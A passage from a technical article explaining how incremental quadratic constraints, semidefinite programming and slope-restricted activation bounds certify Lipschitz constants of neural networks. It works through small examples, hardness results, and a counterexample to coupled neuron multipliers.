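# Incremental quadratic constraints and dissipativity for bounding the sensitivity of neural networks

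## Sensitivity, Lipschitz constants and the matrix tools

Researchers use incremental quadratic constraints and dissipativity, two tools from control theory, to bound the sensitivity of a neural network, meaning how far its output can move when its input moves by a given amount. An incremental quadratic constraint is a quadratic inequality that relates the change in a function's input to the change in its output and holds for every pair of inputs. A dissipative system cannot release more of some energy-like quantity than it receives. For a network, this quantity is a quadratic function of the changes in its signals. Each layer has its own inequality between the quantity it receives and the quantity it releases, and adding these inequalities gives a bound for the whole network.

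Bounds on sensitivity are useful in practice because trained networks can be fragile. An image classifier may change its answer after a change to the pixels that a person would not notice. A search that fails to find such a change does not prove that none exists, whereas a bound on sensitivity covers every input. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) lists several uses of such a bound, including robustness certificates for classifiers and stability analysis of feedback loops in which a network is the controller.

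### Networks, increments and the Lipschitz constant

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous signal by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a bias vector $b_k$, and applies a scalar function $\phi$, the activation function, to every entry:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_k = \phi(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)\ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, l-1, \qquad f(x) = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l .$$

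The network has $l$ weight matrices and so $l-1$ hidden layers. Most examples below use the activation function $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Now give the network two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. Every signal takes two values, and the increment $\Delta$ of a signal is the difference between them: $\Delta x = x' - x$, and likewise $\Delta h_k$ and $\Delta f$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

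$$\|\Delta f\| \le L\,\|\Delta x\| \quad \text{for every pair of inputs,}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary Euclidean length. A gain bound $\gamma$ is any proven upper limit on $L$. The word "proven" matters. Trying a million pairs of inputs and recording the largest ratio gives a number at or below $L$, which is no good for a guarantee, though it does help in judging how much slack a gain bound contains.

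For a linear map $x \mapsto Wx$, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm $\|W\|$: the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, equal to its largest singular value. For other functions the same idea applies to the derivative. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start from Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function has a derivative at almost every point. Then $L$ is the supremum, over those points, of the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. For a network the chain rule gives

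$$J(x) = W_l\, D_{l-1} W_{l-1} \cdots D_1 W_1 ,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activation functions in layer $k$. With relu each slope is 0 or 1 (the neuron is "off" or "on"), so $L$ is a maximum over the on/off patterns that some input actually produces.

The running example is a network small enough to check by eye:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 1).$$

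It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The first weight matrix is the column $(1, 1)^\top$, the biases are $0$ and $-1$, and the second weight matrix is the row $(1, -1)$. For $x < 0$, both neurons are off and $f$ is 0. For $0 < x < 1$, only the first neuron is on and $f$ has slope 1. For $x > 1$, both neurons are on, their slopes cancel, and $f$ stays at 1. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is therefore exactly 1.

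### From a gain bound to a certificate

A classifier has one output per class, the class's score, and it picks the class with the highest score. Suppose class $i$ wins at the input $x$, with a gap $g$ between its score and the runner-up's. Someone then perturbs $x$ by a vector of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. For any rival class $j$, the lead of $i$ over $j$ changes by

$$(e_i - e_j)^\top \Delta f \;\ge\; -\|e_i - e_j\|\,\|\Delta f\| \;\ge\; -\sqrt{2}\, L\, \varepsilon ,$$

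where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and $\sqrt{2}$ is the length of $e_i - e_j$. The lead was at least $g$ to begin with. Hence if

$$g > \sqrt{2}\, L\, \varepsilon ,$$

every lead stays positive and no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the class. A gain bound $\gamma$ can stand in for $L$ here, since that only makes the condition harder to meet.

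If the scores are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.2, the gap between the top two is 2.5, and with $\gamma = 5$ the certificate holds for every $\varepsilon$ below $2.5 / (5\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.354$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the right-hand side, $\sqrt{2}\gamma\varepsilon$, is 2.12, which is less than the gap, so the predicted class cannot change. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it is 2.83 and the test is inconclusive, so a harmful perturbation may or may not exist. With $\gamma = 50$ the same scores would give a radius of only 0.035. The radius is inversely proportional to $\gamma$, which is why it is important to find the smallest $\gamma$ that can be proved. The later section on looseness discusses how useful such radii are for real classifiers.

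The same $\gamma$ applies to every input, so certifying another image takes one run of the network and a subtraction. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is slightly conservative. Bounding the scalar function $f_i - f_j$ directly, with $(e_i - e_j)^\top W_l$ as its last weight matrix, avoids this factor but requires a separate bound for each pair of classes.

### The product bound and its looseness

The simplest gain bound takes the layers one at a time. Relu never enlarges a difference, so

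$$\|\Delta h_k\| \le \|W_k \Delta h_{k-1}\| \le \|W_k\|\,\|\Delta h_{k-1}\| .$$

Chaining these inequalities from the input to the output gives the product bound,

$$L \le \|W_l\|\,\|W_{l-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\| .$$

This is an instance of the general rule that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof. Other activation functions multiply the bound by their own Lipschitz constants. Scaman and Virmaux listed the sigmoid's constant as 1, but Luo and colleagues show that it is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but with four sigmoid layers that bound is 256 times larger than the one using 1/4.

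The product bound takes little compute, since it needs only the largest singular value of each weight matrix. However, it can be loose because it assumes that a single change can be stretched as much as possible by every matrix. In the small network, both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2, twice the true constant. The first matrix sends any change in $x$ equally to both neurons, along the direction $(1, 1)$. The second stretches most along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)$ and maps $(1, 1)$ to zero. The network has a nonzero slope only because relu can switch off one neuron and turn $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, which lies at 45 degrees to both directions.

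In general the product equals $L$ only if the activations in each layer carry the direction that $W_k$ stretches most onto the direction that $W_{k+1}$ stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux point out that a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 can turn one vector towards another only to a limited extent. In an idealised case where the two directions are independent random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space, they find that the best alignment any such matrix can achieve tends to $1/\pi$. If each weight matrix also has one dominant singular value, the product bound is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer, or roughly 97 for a network with five weight matrices. Trained weights are not random and their singular values are less lopsided, so this figure illustrates why the bound is loose more than it predicts how loose it will be for a trained network.

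In trained networks, the measured overshoot is smaller than this idealised rate implies, but it still grows quickly with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on data with only two input dimensions, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33.0, about 5 times the grid search value of 6.56. With ten layers, it was 19,248, about 1,100 times the grid search value of 17.1. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound was $3.62 \times 10^7$. With that bound, a score gap of 10 certifies a radius of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

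### Exact computation is hard

For a relu network, one could compute $L$ exactly by using the Jacobian formula to go through the on/off patterns and taking the largest spectral norm. But $n$ hidden neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns, and Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing $L$ is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute $L$ in polynomial time for all networks.

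The proof uses a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output whose weights all equal 1. Let $\sigma_k$ be 1 if neuron $k$ is on and 0 if it is off. The Jacobian is then $\sigma^\top W_1$, and its squared length is $\sigma^\top W_1 W_1^\top \sigma$. If the rows of $W_1$ are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so finding $L$ means maximising this convex quadratic function over all the corners of a cube, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

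Even a weak approximation of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that for any constant $c > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks with $d$ inputs and one output within a factor of order $d^{1-c}$. They measured the input change by the sum of its absolute entries (the $\ell_1$ norm) or by the largest of them (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so their theorem does not cover the Euclidean norm.

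Their proof starts from a hard problem, finding the largest independent set in a graph (the largest set of vertices no two of which share an edge), and turns the graph into a network. Each vertex becomes an input, which first passes through the function $\mathrm{relu}(x+1) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1) - 1$, a stretched and shifted version of the small network above. The next layer has one neuron per vertex, which turns on only when that vertex's value is close to $+1$ and all its neighbours' values are close to $-1$. Two adjacent vertices cannot both meet this condition, so the neurons that are on together always mark an independent set. With suitable output weights, the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient equals the size of the largest independent set.

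Jordan and Dimakis's theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, and comes with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation from the same week. P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow noted a few days later in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

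The inapproximability result still holds, because it does not need so strong an assumption. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) restates it as NP-hardness, so P ≠ NP is enough. The same paper uses work by Froese and co-authors to show that approximating the Lipschitz constant of three-layer relu networks within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. This stronger result also covers the Euclidean norm. It follows from the NP-hardness of deciding whether a smaller network without biases ever produces a positive output. Applying a relu to that network's output gives a network whose Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the original output is never positive. Any multiplicative approximation would have to distinguish zero from nonzero, and would therefore solve the decision problem.

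A running-time bound in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* is now unproven because it assumed the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The bound, which may still be true, excludes algorithms for two-layer networks that run in time $\rho(d) \cdot N^{o(d)}$, where $N$ is the input length in bits and $\rho$ is any function. The refutation is unlikely to make verification software faster. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

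All of these results concern worst cases. Jordan and Dimakis themselves computed exact constants over small regions of input space, for networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, in about 69 seconds on average. Their method takes exponential time in the worst case, and they did not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. Those classifiers require a method between exact computation and the product bound, one that runs in polynomial time but accounts for how neighbouring layers fit together.

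### Proving quadratic inequalities with matrices

Squaring both sides of a gain bound gives a quadratic inequality, $\gamma^2 \|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta f\|^2 \ge 0$. Matrix theory has a standard way to prove such inequalities.

A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. For example, $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ is positive semidefinite because it gives $(v_1 - v_2)^2$, but $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ is not, because $v = (1, -1)$ gives $-2$. A computer can check this condition without testing every vector, by checking that all eigenvalues of $M$ are nonnegative. For a linear map $W$, for instance, $\gamma$ is a gain bound exactly when $\gamma^2 I - W^\top W \succeq 0$.

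Relu is not linear, but its increments still obey a quadratic inequality. If its input changes by $u$, its output changes by some $w$ between 0 and $u$, and therefore $w(u - w) \ge 0$. Does that alone imply $w^2 \le u^2$? The S-procedure is a way to answer such questions. To prove that $q_0(v) \ge 0$ wherever $q_1(v) \ge 0, \dots, q_m(v) \ge 0$, look for nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$ such that

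$$q_0(v) - \lambda_1 q_1(v) - \dots - \lambda_m q_m(v) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } v .$$

If such weights exist, then $q_0$ is at least a sum of nonnegative terms wherever the constraints hold. In the relu case the weight 2 works:

$$u^2 - w^2 - 2w(u - w) = (u - w)^2 \ge 0 .$$

If there is only one constraint and it holds strictly at some point, a suitable weight exists whenever the implication is true. With several constraints, the implication can be true even when no suitable weights exist, so a bound from the S-procedure may be looser than the constraints allow.

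The weight 2 need not come from a lucky guess. Leave $\lambda$ unknown, write $g$ for $\gamma^2$, and look for the smallest $g$ such that $g u^2 - w^2 - \lambda w (u - w) \ge 0$ for all $u$ and $w$. In matrix form the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} g & -\lambda/2 \\ -\lambda/2 & \lambda - 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The entries depend linearly on the unknowns $g$ and $\lambda$, so this is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimising a linear objective (here $g$) subject to LMIs is a semidefinite program (SDP). The points that satisfy an LMI form a convex set, so every local minimum of an SDP is global. Under mild conditions, solvers reach any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

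This one is small enough to solve by hand with the Schur complement. If $C$ is positive definite (meaning $v^\top C v > 0$ for every nonzero $v$), then

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ B^\top & C \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad A - B C^{-1} B^\top \succeq 0 .$$

This holds because minimizing the quadratic form over the second part of the vector, with the first part fixed, leaves the quadratic form of $A - B C^{-1} B^\top$. In the relu example, $\lambda$ has to exceed 1, and the condition becomes $g \ge \lambda^2 / (4(\lambda - 1))$. Because $\lambda^2 - 4(\lambda - 1) = (\lambda - 2)^2$, the right-hand side is at least 1, with equality at $\lambda = 2$. The smallest possible $g$ is therefore 1, which is relu's true Lipschitz constant, and the weight $\lambda = 2$ proves it.

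The Schur complement is just as useful in the other direction. The condition $\gamma^2 I - W^\top W \succeq 0$ is quadratic in $W$, but it is equivalent to

$$\begin{pmatrix} \gamma^2 I & W^\top \\ W & I \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 ,$$

which is linear in $W$. That matters once the weights themselves are unknowns, as they are during training.

Fazlyab and colleagues set up an SDP of this kind for an entire network and named it LipSDP. With one weight per neuron, it certifies a gain of 1 for the small network, where the product bound gives 2. The LMI appears in the section on the global gain bound.

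## Quadratic inequalities for elementwise activation functions

The inequality $w(u - w) \ge 0$, which relu's increments obey, is one member of a family that covers nearly every activation function in use. Let $v = W_k h_{k-1} + b_k$ be the vector that enters the activation functions of a layer (the pre-activation), and let $w = \phi(v)$ be the vector that leaves them. The function $\phi$ satisfies the incremental quadratic constraint defined by a symmetric matrix $M$ if

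$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} M \begin{pmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{pmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every pair of inputs } v, v' .$$

The definition also applies to whole networks. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) point out in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* that a gain bound is itself an incremental quadratic constraint, with $\gamma^2 I$ and $-I$ as the diagonal blocks of $M$ and zeros elsewhere. The task is therefore to derive one such constraint for the network from many simpler ones for its neurons.

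### Origins in control theory

Control engineers have long used quadratic inequalities to describe components that are awkward to model exactly, such as an actuator that saturates or a delay of unknown length. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, a report that became a journal article in 1997, put these inequalities into a common form:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \begin{pmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \hat w(j\omega) \end{pmatrix}^{\!*} \Pi(j\omega) \begin{pmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \hat w(j\omega) \end{pmatrix} d\omega \ge 0 .$$

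Here $v$ and $w$ are the component's input and output signals over time, the hats denote Fourier transforms, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and the matrix $\Pi$ may vary with the frequency $\omega$. If $\Pi$ is constant, the inequality only requires some quadratic function of the input and output to have a nonnegative total over time. Megretski and Rantzer credit Yakubovich with the name. He also used the S-procedure in the 1970s to combine several constraints.

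One of their examples shows how much the provable range of stability depends on the choice of constraints. In a feedback loop with amplification $k$, the actuator passes on signals between $-1$ and $1$ and clips anything outside that range. Describing the clipping by the single matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ proves that the loop is stable for $k$ up to about 8.12. A second constraint, from the Popov criterion, raises the limit for the same loop to 8.90. A further family of constraints, due to Zames and Falb, holds because the clipping function is odd and never decreases, and it proves stability for every positive $k$.

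The incremental version came from the design of observers, algorithms that estimate a system's hidden state from its measured outputs. An observer runs a copy of the system's equations, so its error depends on the difference between each nonlinear term's values at the true and estimated states. An inequality about one input at a time constrains that difference only weakly. Açıkmeşe and Corless, in *Observers for Systems with Nonlinearities Satisfying an Incremental Quadratic Inequality* (2005), imposed the quadratic inequality on increments. They tested the method on a model of an underwater vehicle whose thrust and drag grow like $v|v|$. That function has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit, but it never decreases, so it satisfies $\Delta v\,\Delta w \ge 0$. This constraint was enough to design an observer, and in simulation its estimates reached the true state in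 under half a second.

Their later journal article, *Observers for systems with nonlinearities satisfying incremental quadratic constraints* (2011), is the source Hashemi and colleagues credit for their definition. Fazlyab and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2019 with LipSDP.

### From slope limits to a matrix

A scalar function $\phi$ is slope-restricted on $[\alpha, \beta]$ if the slope of every chord of its graph lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

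$$\alpha \le s \le \beta, \qquad s = \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta v}, \qquad \text{whenever } \Delta v \ne 0 .$$

A number $s$ lies in this interval exactly when $(s - \alpha)(s - \beta) \le 0$. Multiplying by $(\Delta v)^2$ removes the fraction:

$$(\Delta w - \alpha \Delta v)(\Delta w - \beta \Delta v) \le 0 .$$

Expanding the product, reversing the sign and doubling (which keeps fractions out of the matrix) gives

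$$-2\alpha\beta (\Delta v)^2 + 2(\alpha + \beta)\Delta v \Delta w - 2(\Delta w)^2
= \begin{pmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta & \alpha + \beta \\ \alpha + \beta & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{pmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

Each step is reversible when $\Delta v \ne 0$, so for a single neuron the quadratic inequality is equivalent to the two slope limits.

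For a differentiable function, Hashemi and colleagues take the slope limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be the infimum and supremum of the derivative. This works because, by the mean value theorem, the slope of each chord equals the derivative at some point between its endpoints. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, but its chord slopes are easy to find directly.

| Activation | Formula | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
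|---|---|---|---|
| relu | $\max(0, v)$ | 0 | 1 |
| leaky relu, $0 < a < 1$ | $\max(av, v)$ | $a$ | 1 |
| tanh | $\tanh v$ | 0 | 1 |
| sigmoid | $1/(1 + e^{-v})$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| GELU | $v$ times the normal distribution function at $v$ | $-0.129$ | 1.129 |

For the sigmoid, Fazlyab and colleagues use the looser limit $\beta = 1$, while Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) use the tight one in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Fazlyab and colleagues also state that every activation function used in deep learning has $\alpha \ge 0$. GELU, which is common in language models, is a counterexample because it decreases slightly before it rises. The method still applies because the derivation doesn't require $\alpha$ to be nonnegative. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states the result for any finite slope limits, including negative ones.

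As a numerical check, suppose relu's input changes from $v = -1$ to $v' = 2$. Then $\Delta v = 3$ and $\Delta w = 2 - 0 = 2$, so the chord has slope $2/3$. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the quadratic form is $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 2^2 = 4$, which is nonnegative as required. For leaky relu with $a = 0.1$, the same inputs give $\Delta w = 2.1$, and the form is $-0.2 \cdot 9 + 2.2 \cdot 6.3 - 2 \cdot 4.41 = 3.24$. An increment that relu cannot produce, such as $\Delta v = 1$ with $\Delta w = 1.5$, gives $3 - 4.5 = -1.5$. If both inputs lie on the same side of relu's kink, the form is zero.

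Slope limits that are too wide still give a valid bound, but a weaker one. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) singles out two ranges, $[-1, 1]$ and $[0, 1]$, and the small network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ shows the difference between them. For $[-1, 1]$ the constraint reduces to $(\Delta w)^2 \le (\Delta v)^2$. That only says that a neuron never enlarges a difference, which is all that the product bound uses. Both neurons of the small network receive the same increment $\Delta x$, so

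$$\Delta f = (s_1 - s_2)\,\Delta x ,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their chord slopes. If the slopes can lie anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, then $s_1 - s_2$ can be as large as 2, and 2 is the product bound. If they lie in $[0, 1]$, the difference is at most 1 in size, and 1 is the true Lipschitz constant. The whole improvement comes from knowing that relu never decreases.

### One weight per neuron

A layer with $n$ neurons has $n$ of these inequalities. Write $q_i \ge 0$ for the one that belongs to neuron $i$. Multiplying each by a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and adding them up gives $\sum_i \lambda_i q_i \ge 0$. With the multiplier $\Lambda$, the diagonal matrix that holds the weights, this becomes

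$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta \Lambda & (\alpha + \beta)\Lambda \\ (\alpha + \beta)\Lambda & -2\Lambda \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{pmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

Each $q_i$ is nonnegative, so their weighted sum is nonnegative for any choice of nonnegative weights. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 recovers the inequality for a single neuron, so the constraints for all choices of weights together imply the $n$ separate inequalities. The weights set how much each neuron's inequality contributes to the proof. The trained network does not determine them, so an optimiser can choose the weights that give the smallest gain bound.

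The slope limits can also differ between neurons. Hashemi and colleagues give neuron $i$ its own limits $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, so the diagonal entries $\alpha\beta\lambda_i$ become $\alpha_i\beta_i\lambda_i$ and $(\alpha+\beta)\lambda_i$ become $(\alpha_i+\beta_i)\lambda_i$. They use this for slope limits that hold only in a region of input space, which a later section covers.

A two-neuron example shows what separate weights are worth. Let $W_1$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, let $W_2$ have entries $1/10$ and 1, and leave out the biases. Since $\mathrm{relu}(10x)/10 = \mathrm{relu}(x)$, the network just applies relu to each of its two inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound is 10. The two coordinates do not interact here, so the S-procedure and the Schur complement give two separate conditions for a gain bound $\gamma$:

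$$\gamma^2 \ge \frac{100\lambda_1^2}{2\lambda_1 - 0.01} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma^2 \ge \frac{\lambda_2^2}{2\lambda_2 - 1} ,$$

with both denominators positive. The weights $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ bring both right-hand sides down to 1, so they prove the exact constant. (The matrix above already contains a factor of 2, so a weight of 1 here matches the weight of 2 in the earlier relu calculation.) If both neurons had to share one weight, the best choice would be 0.505, and the bound would be 5.05. The first neuron works on a scale ten times larger than the second, and a shared weight cannot suit both.

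Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, but Pauli and colleagues found a counterexample, which the next section examines.

### Why the constraint compares two inputs

The older sector condition, which Megretski and Rantzer include in their catalogue of constraints, has the same 2-by-2 matrix but applies it to the values $v$ and $\phi(v)$ themselves:

$$\alpha v^2 \le v\,\phi(v) \le \beta v^2 \quad \text{for every } v .$$

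This limits the slope of the line from the origin to each point of the graph, but not the slope between two other points. Consider a function $\psi$ that is 0 up to $v = 1$, equals $11(v - 1)$ from there to $v = 1.1$, and equals $v$ after that. Its value lies between 0 and $v$, so it satisfies the sector condition with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, as relu does. Between $v = 1$ and $v' = 1.1$, however, the increments are $\Delta v = 0.1$ and $\Delta w = 1.1$, so the chord has slope 11. The incremental form there is $2 \cdot 1.1 \cdot (0.1 - 1.1) = -2.2$, so $\psi$ violates the incremental constraint.

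The sector condition implies that $|\psi(v)| \le |v|$. Reading this as a bound of 1 on the incremental gain would underestimate that gain by a factor of 11, and a steeper climb in $\psi$ would make the error arbitrarily large. The mistake would be serious for a robustness certificate, which has to cover small changes around an arbitrary image, because few images are near zero.

An ordinary constraint can be enough when the question involves one special point. For example, to show that a system with a neural controller settles at an equilibrium $x_\star$, Hashemi and colleagues only need to compare each state $x$ with $x_\star$. The sector condition around zero is the same comparison with the equilibrium at the origin, but it requires the activation function to pass through the origin. The sigmoid equals $1/2$ at 0, so it fails the condition for every negative $v$ unless it is shifted first.

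Increments make the shift unnecessary because the bias cancels in $\Delta v = W_k \Delta h_{k-1}$, as does any constant added to the activation function.

At any single input, relu satisfies $\phi(v)(v - \phi(v)) = 0$, because its value is either 0 or $v$. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* that the weights on this equation can have either sign, since the weighted term is always zero. The incremental version is only an inequality (the pair $-1$ and $2$ gave 4 above), so its weights have to be nonnegative.

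### What the constraint leaves out

The incremental constraint allows each neuron to have any slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, chosen independently for each neuron and each pair of inputs. In an actual function, the slopes over different pairs of inputs are related. For example, relu has slope 1 from $v = 1$ to $v = 2$ and from 2 to 3, so its slope from 1 to 3 must also be 1, but the constraint would allow 0.

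For an isolated relu layer whose pre-activations can take any values, every combination of slopes between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair of inputs. A positive increment $\Delta v$ has slope $s$ if it starts at $v = -(1 - s)\Delta v$, because the fraction $s$ of the step then lies above zero. In a network, the weights and biases make the pre-activations depend on one another, which rules out many combinations. In the small network, the second neuron's pre-activation is always 1 less than the first's. Since relu is convex, the slope $s_2$ can never exceed $s_1$, so the combination $s_1 = 0$, $s_2 = 1$ never occurs, even though the constraint allows it.

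In the small network this does no damage, because the permitted combination $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 0$ gives a change of the same size. With different output weights it does. The network

$$2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$$

has slope 0, then $-1$, then $1$ as $x$ increases, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its chord slope is $2s_2 - s_1$, which the impossible combination would raise to 2. No proof that uses only the slope limits can therefore give a gain bound below 2. The weights $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 4$ do prove 2, compared with a product bound of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

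The relative overestimate can be arbitrarily large. If the bias of $-1$ in the original small network is changed to 0, the network computes $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x) = 0$, which has Lipschitz constant 0. The gain bound is still 1, because the biases cancel before the bound is calculated. A global bound of this kind holds for every choice of biases. It also holds if tanh replaces relu in some or all of the neurons, since tanh obeys the same slope limits. It in effect bounds the worst member of a large family of networks, and the trained network may be far from the worst. Some looseness is unavoidable for any polynomial-time method, given the hardness results for approximating the Lipschitz constant. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), which uses the same kind of constraint to design controllers, likewise accepts added conservatism in exchange for a problem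 that LMIs can express.

Diagonal weights also leave out some valid constraints, even for an isolated layer. Vahedi Noori and colleagues worked out the complete set of incremental quadratic constraints that a relu layer satisfies. Relu is a linear map once the signs of all $n$ pre-activations are known. Two inputs have $2^n \cdot 2^n = 4^n$ possible combinations of signs, or about a million for ten neurons. A matrix $M$ is valid exactly when it passes a copositivity test for each combination, meaning that a quadratic form is nonnegative on all vectors with nonnegative entries.

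The diagonal family is only part of the full set of valid constraints. The researchers had first conjectured that it was complete, but then found examples in which other valid constraints gave smaller bounds. The missing constraints follow from the same slope limits, but no weighted sum of the single-neuron inequalities produces them, because they involve products of increments from different neurons.

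## Constraints that couple neurons and activations that act on groups

All neurons in a layer apply the same function, and diagonal multipliers make no use of that. Fazlyab and colleagues tried to exploit it in 2019. For each pair of neurons, they added a term with its own nonnegative weight to the multiplier:

$$\Lambda = \sum_i \lambda_{ii}\, e_i e_i^\top + \sum_{i<j} \lambda_{ij}\,(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top .$$

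They then used this matrix exactly where the diagonal one had been. With relu's slope limits of 0 and 1, the term for neurons 1 and 2 amounts to the claim that

$$2(\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)\big[(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2) - (\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)\big] \ge 0$$

for every pair of inputs. The claim is false. Let the first neuron's pre-activation move from 0 to 1 and the second's from $-2$ to $-1$. Both input increments are 1, but the output increments are 1 and 0, so the left-hand side is $2 \cdot 1 \cdot (0 - 1) = -2$.

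### Where the proof fails

The proof starts from the fact that, for a single input, the points $(v_i, \phi(v_i))$ and $(v_j, \phi(v_j))$ of two neurons lie on the same graph, so the chord between them has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Coupling is therefore valid for the values of a repeated function. *Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) proves a similar lemma for repeated monotone functions and notes that the lemma fails in general when the neurons apply different functions.

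To get from values to increments, Fazlyab and colleagues shifted the activation function to each neuron's current operating point:

$$\tilde\phi_i(\delta) = \phi(v_i + \delta) - \phi(v_i) .$$

Each shifted function passes through the origin and has the same slope limits. But the shifted functions differ because their operating points $v_i$ differ, so the single-input statement no longer applies to them. In the counterexample, the shifted functions are $\mathrm{relu}(\delta)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(\delta - 2)$. At $\delta = 1$ their values are 1 and 0, so the line through the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ is vertical.

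This kind of multiplier is invalid for relu whenever $\Lambda$ has a nonzero off-diagonal entry, say $\Lambda_{12}$. Let the output of neuron 1 change by the same amount as its input, and let the input of neuron 2 change while its output stays fixed, with all other increments zero. The quadratic form then reduces to $2\Lambda_{12}\,\Delta v_1 \Delta v_2$, which is negative for some choice of the signs of $\Delta v_1$ and $\Delta v_2$. A valid coupling for relu therefore needs a matrix $M$ with a different block structure.

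### A certified gain of zero

For the small network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, the false lemma gives a gain bound of 0. Both neurons receive the increment $\Delta x$, so $\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2 = 0$, and the claimed inequality becomes

$$-2(\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)^2 = -2(\Delta f)^2 \ge 0 .$$

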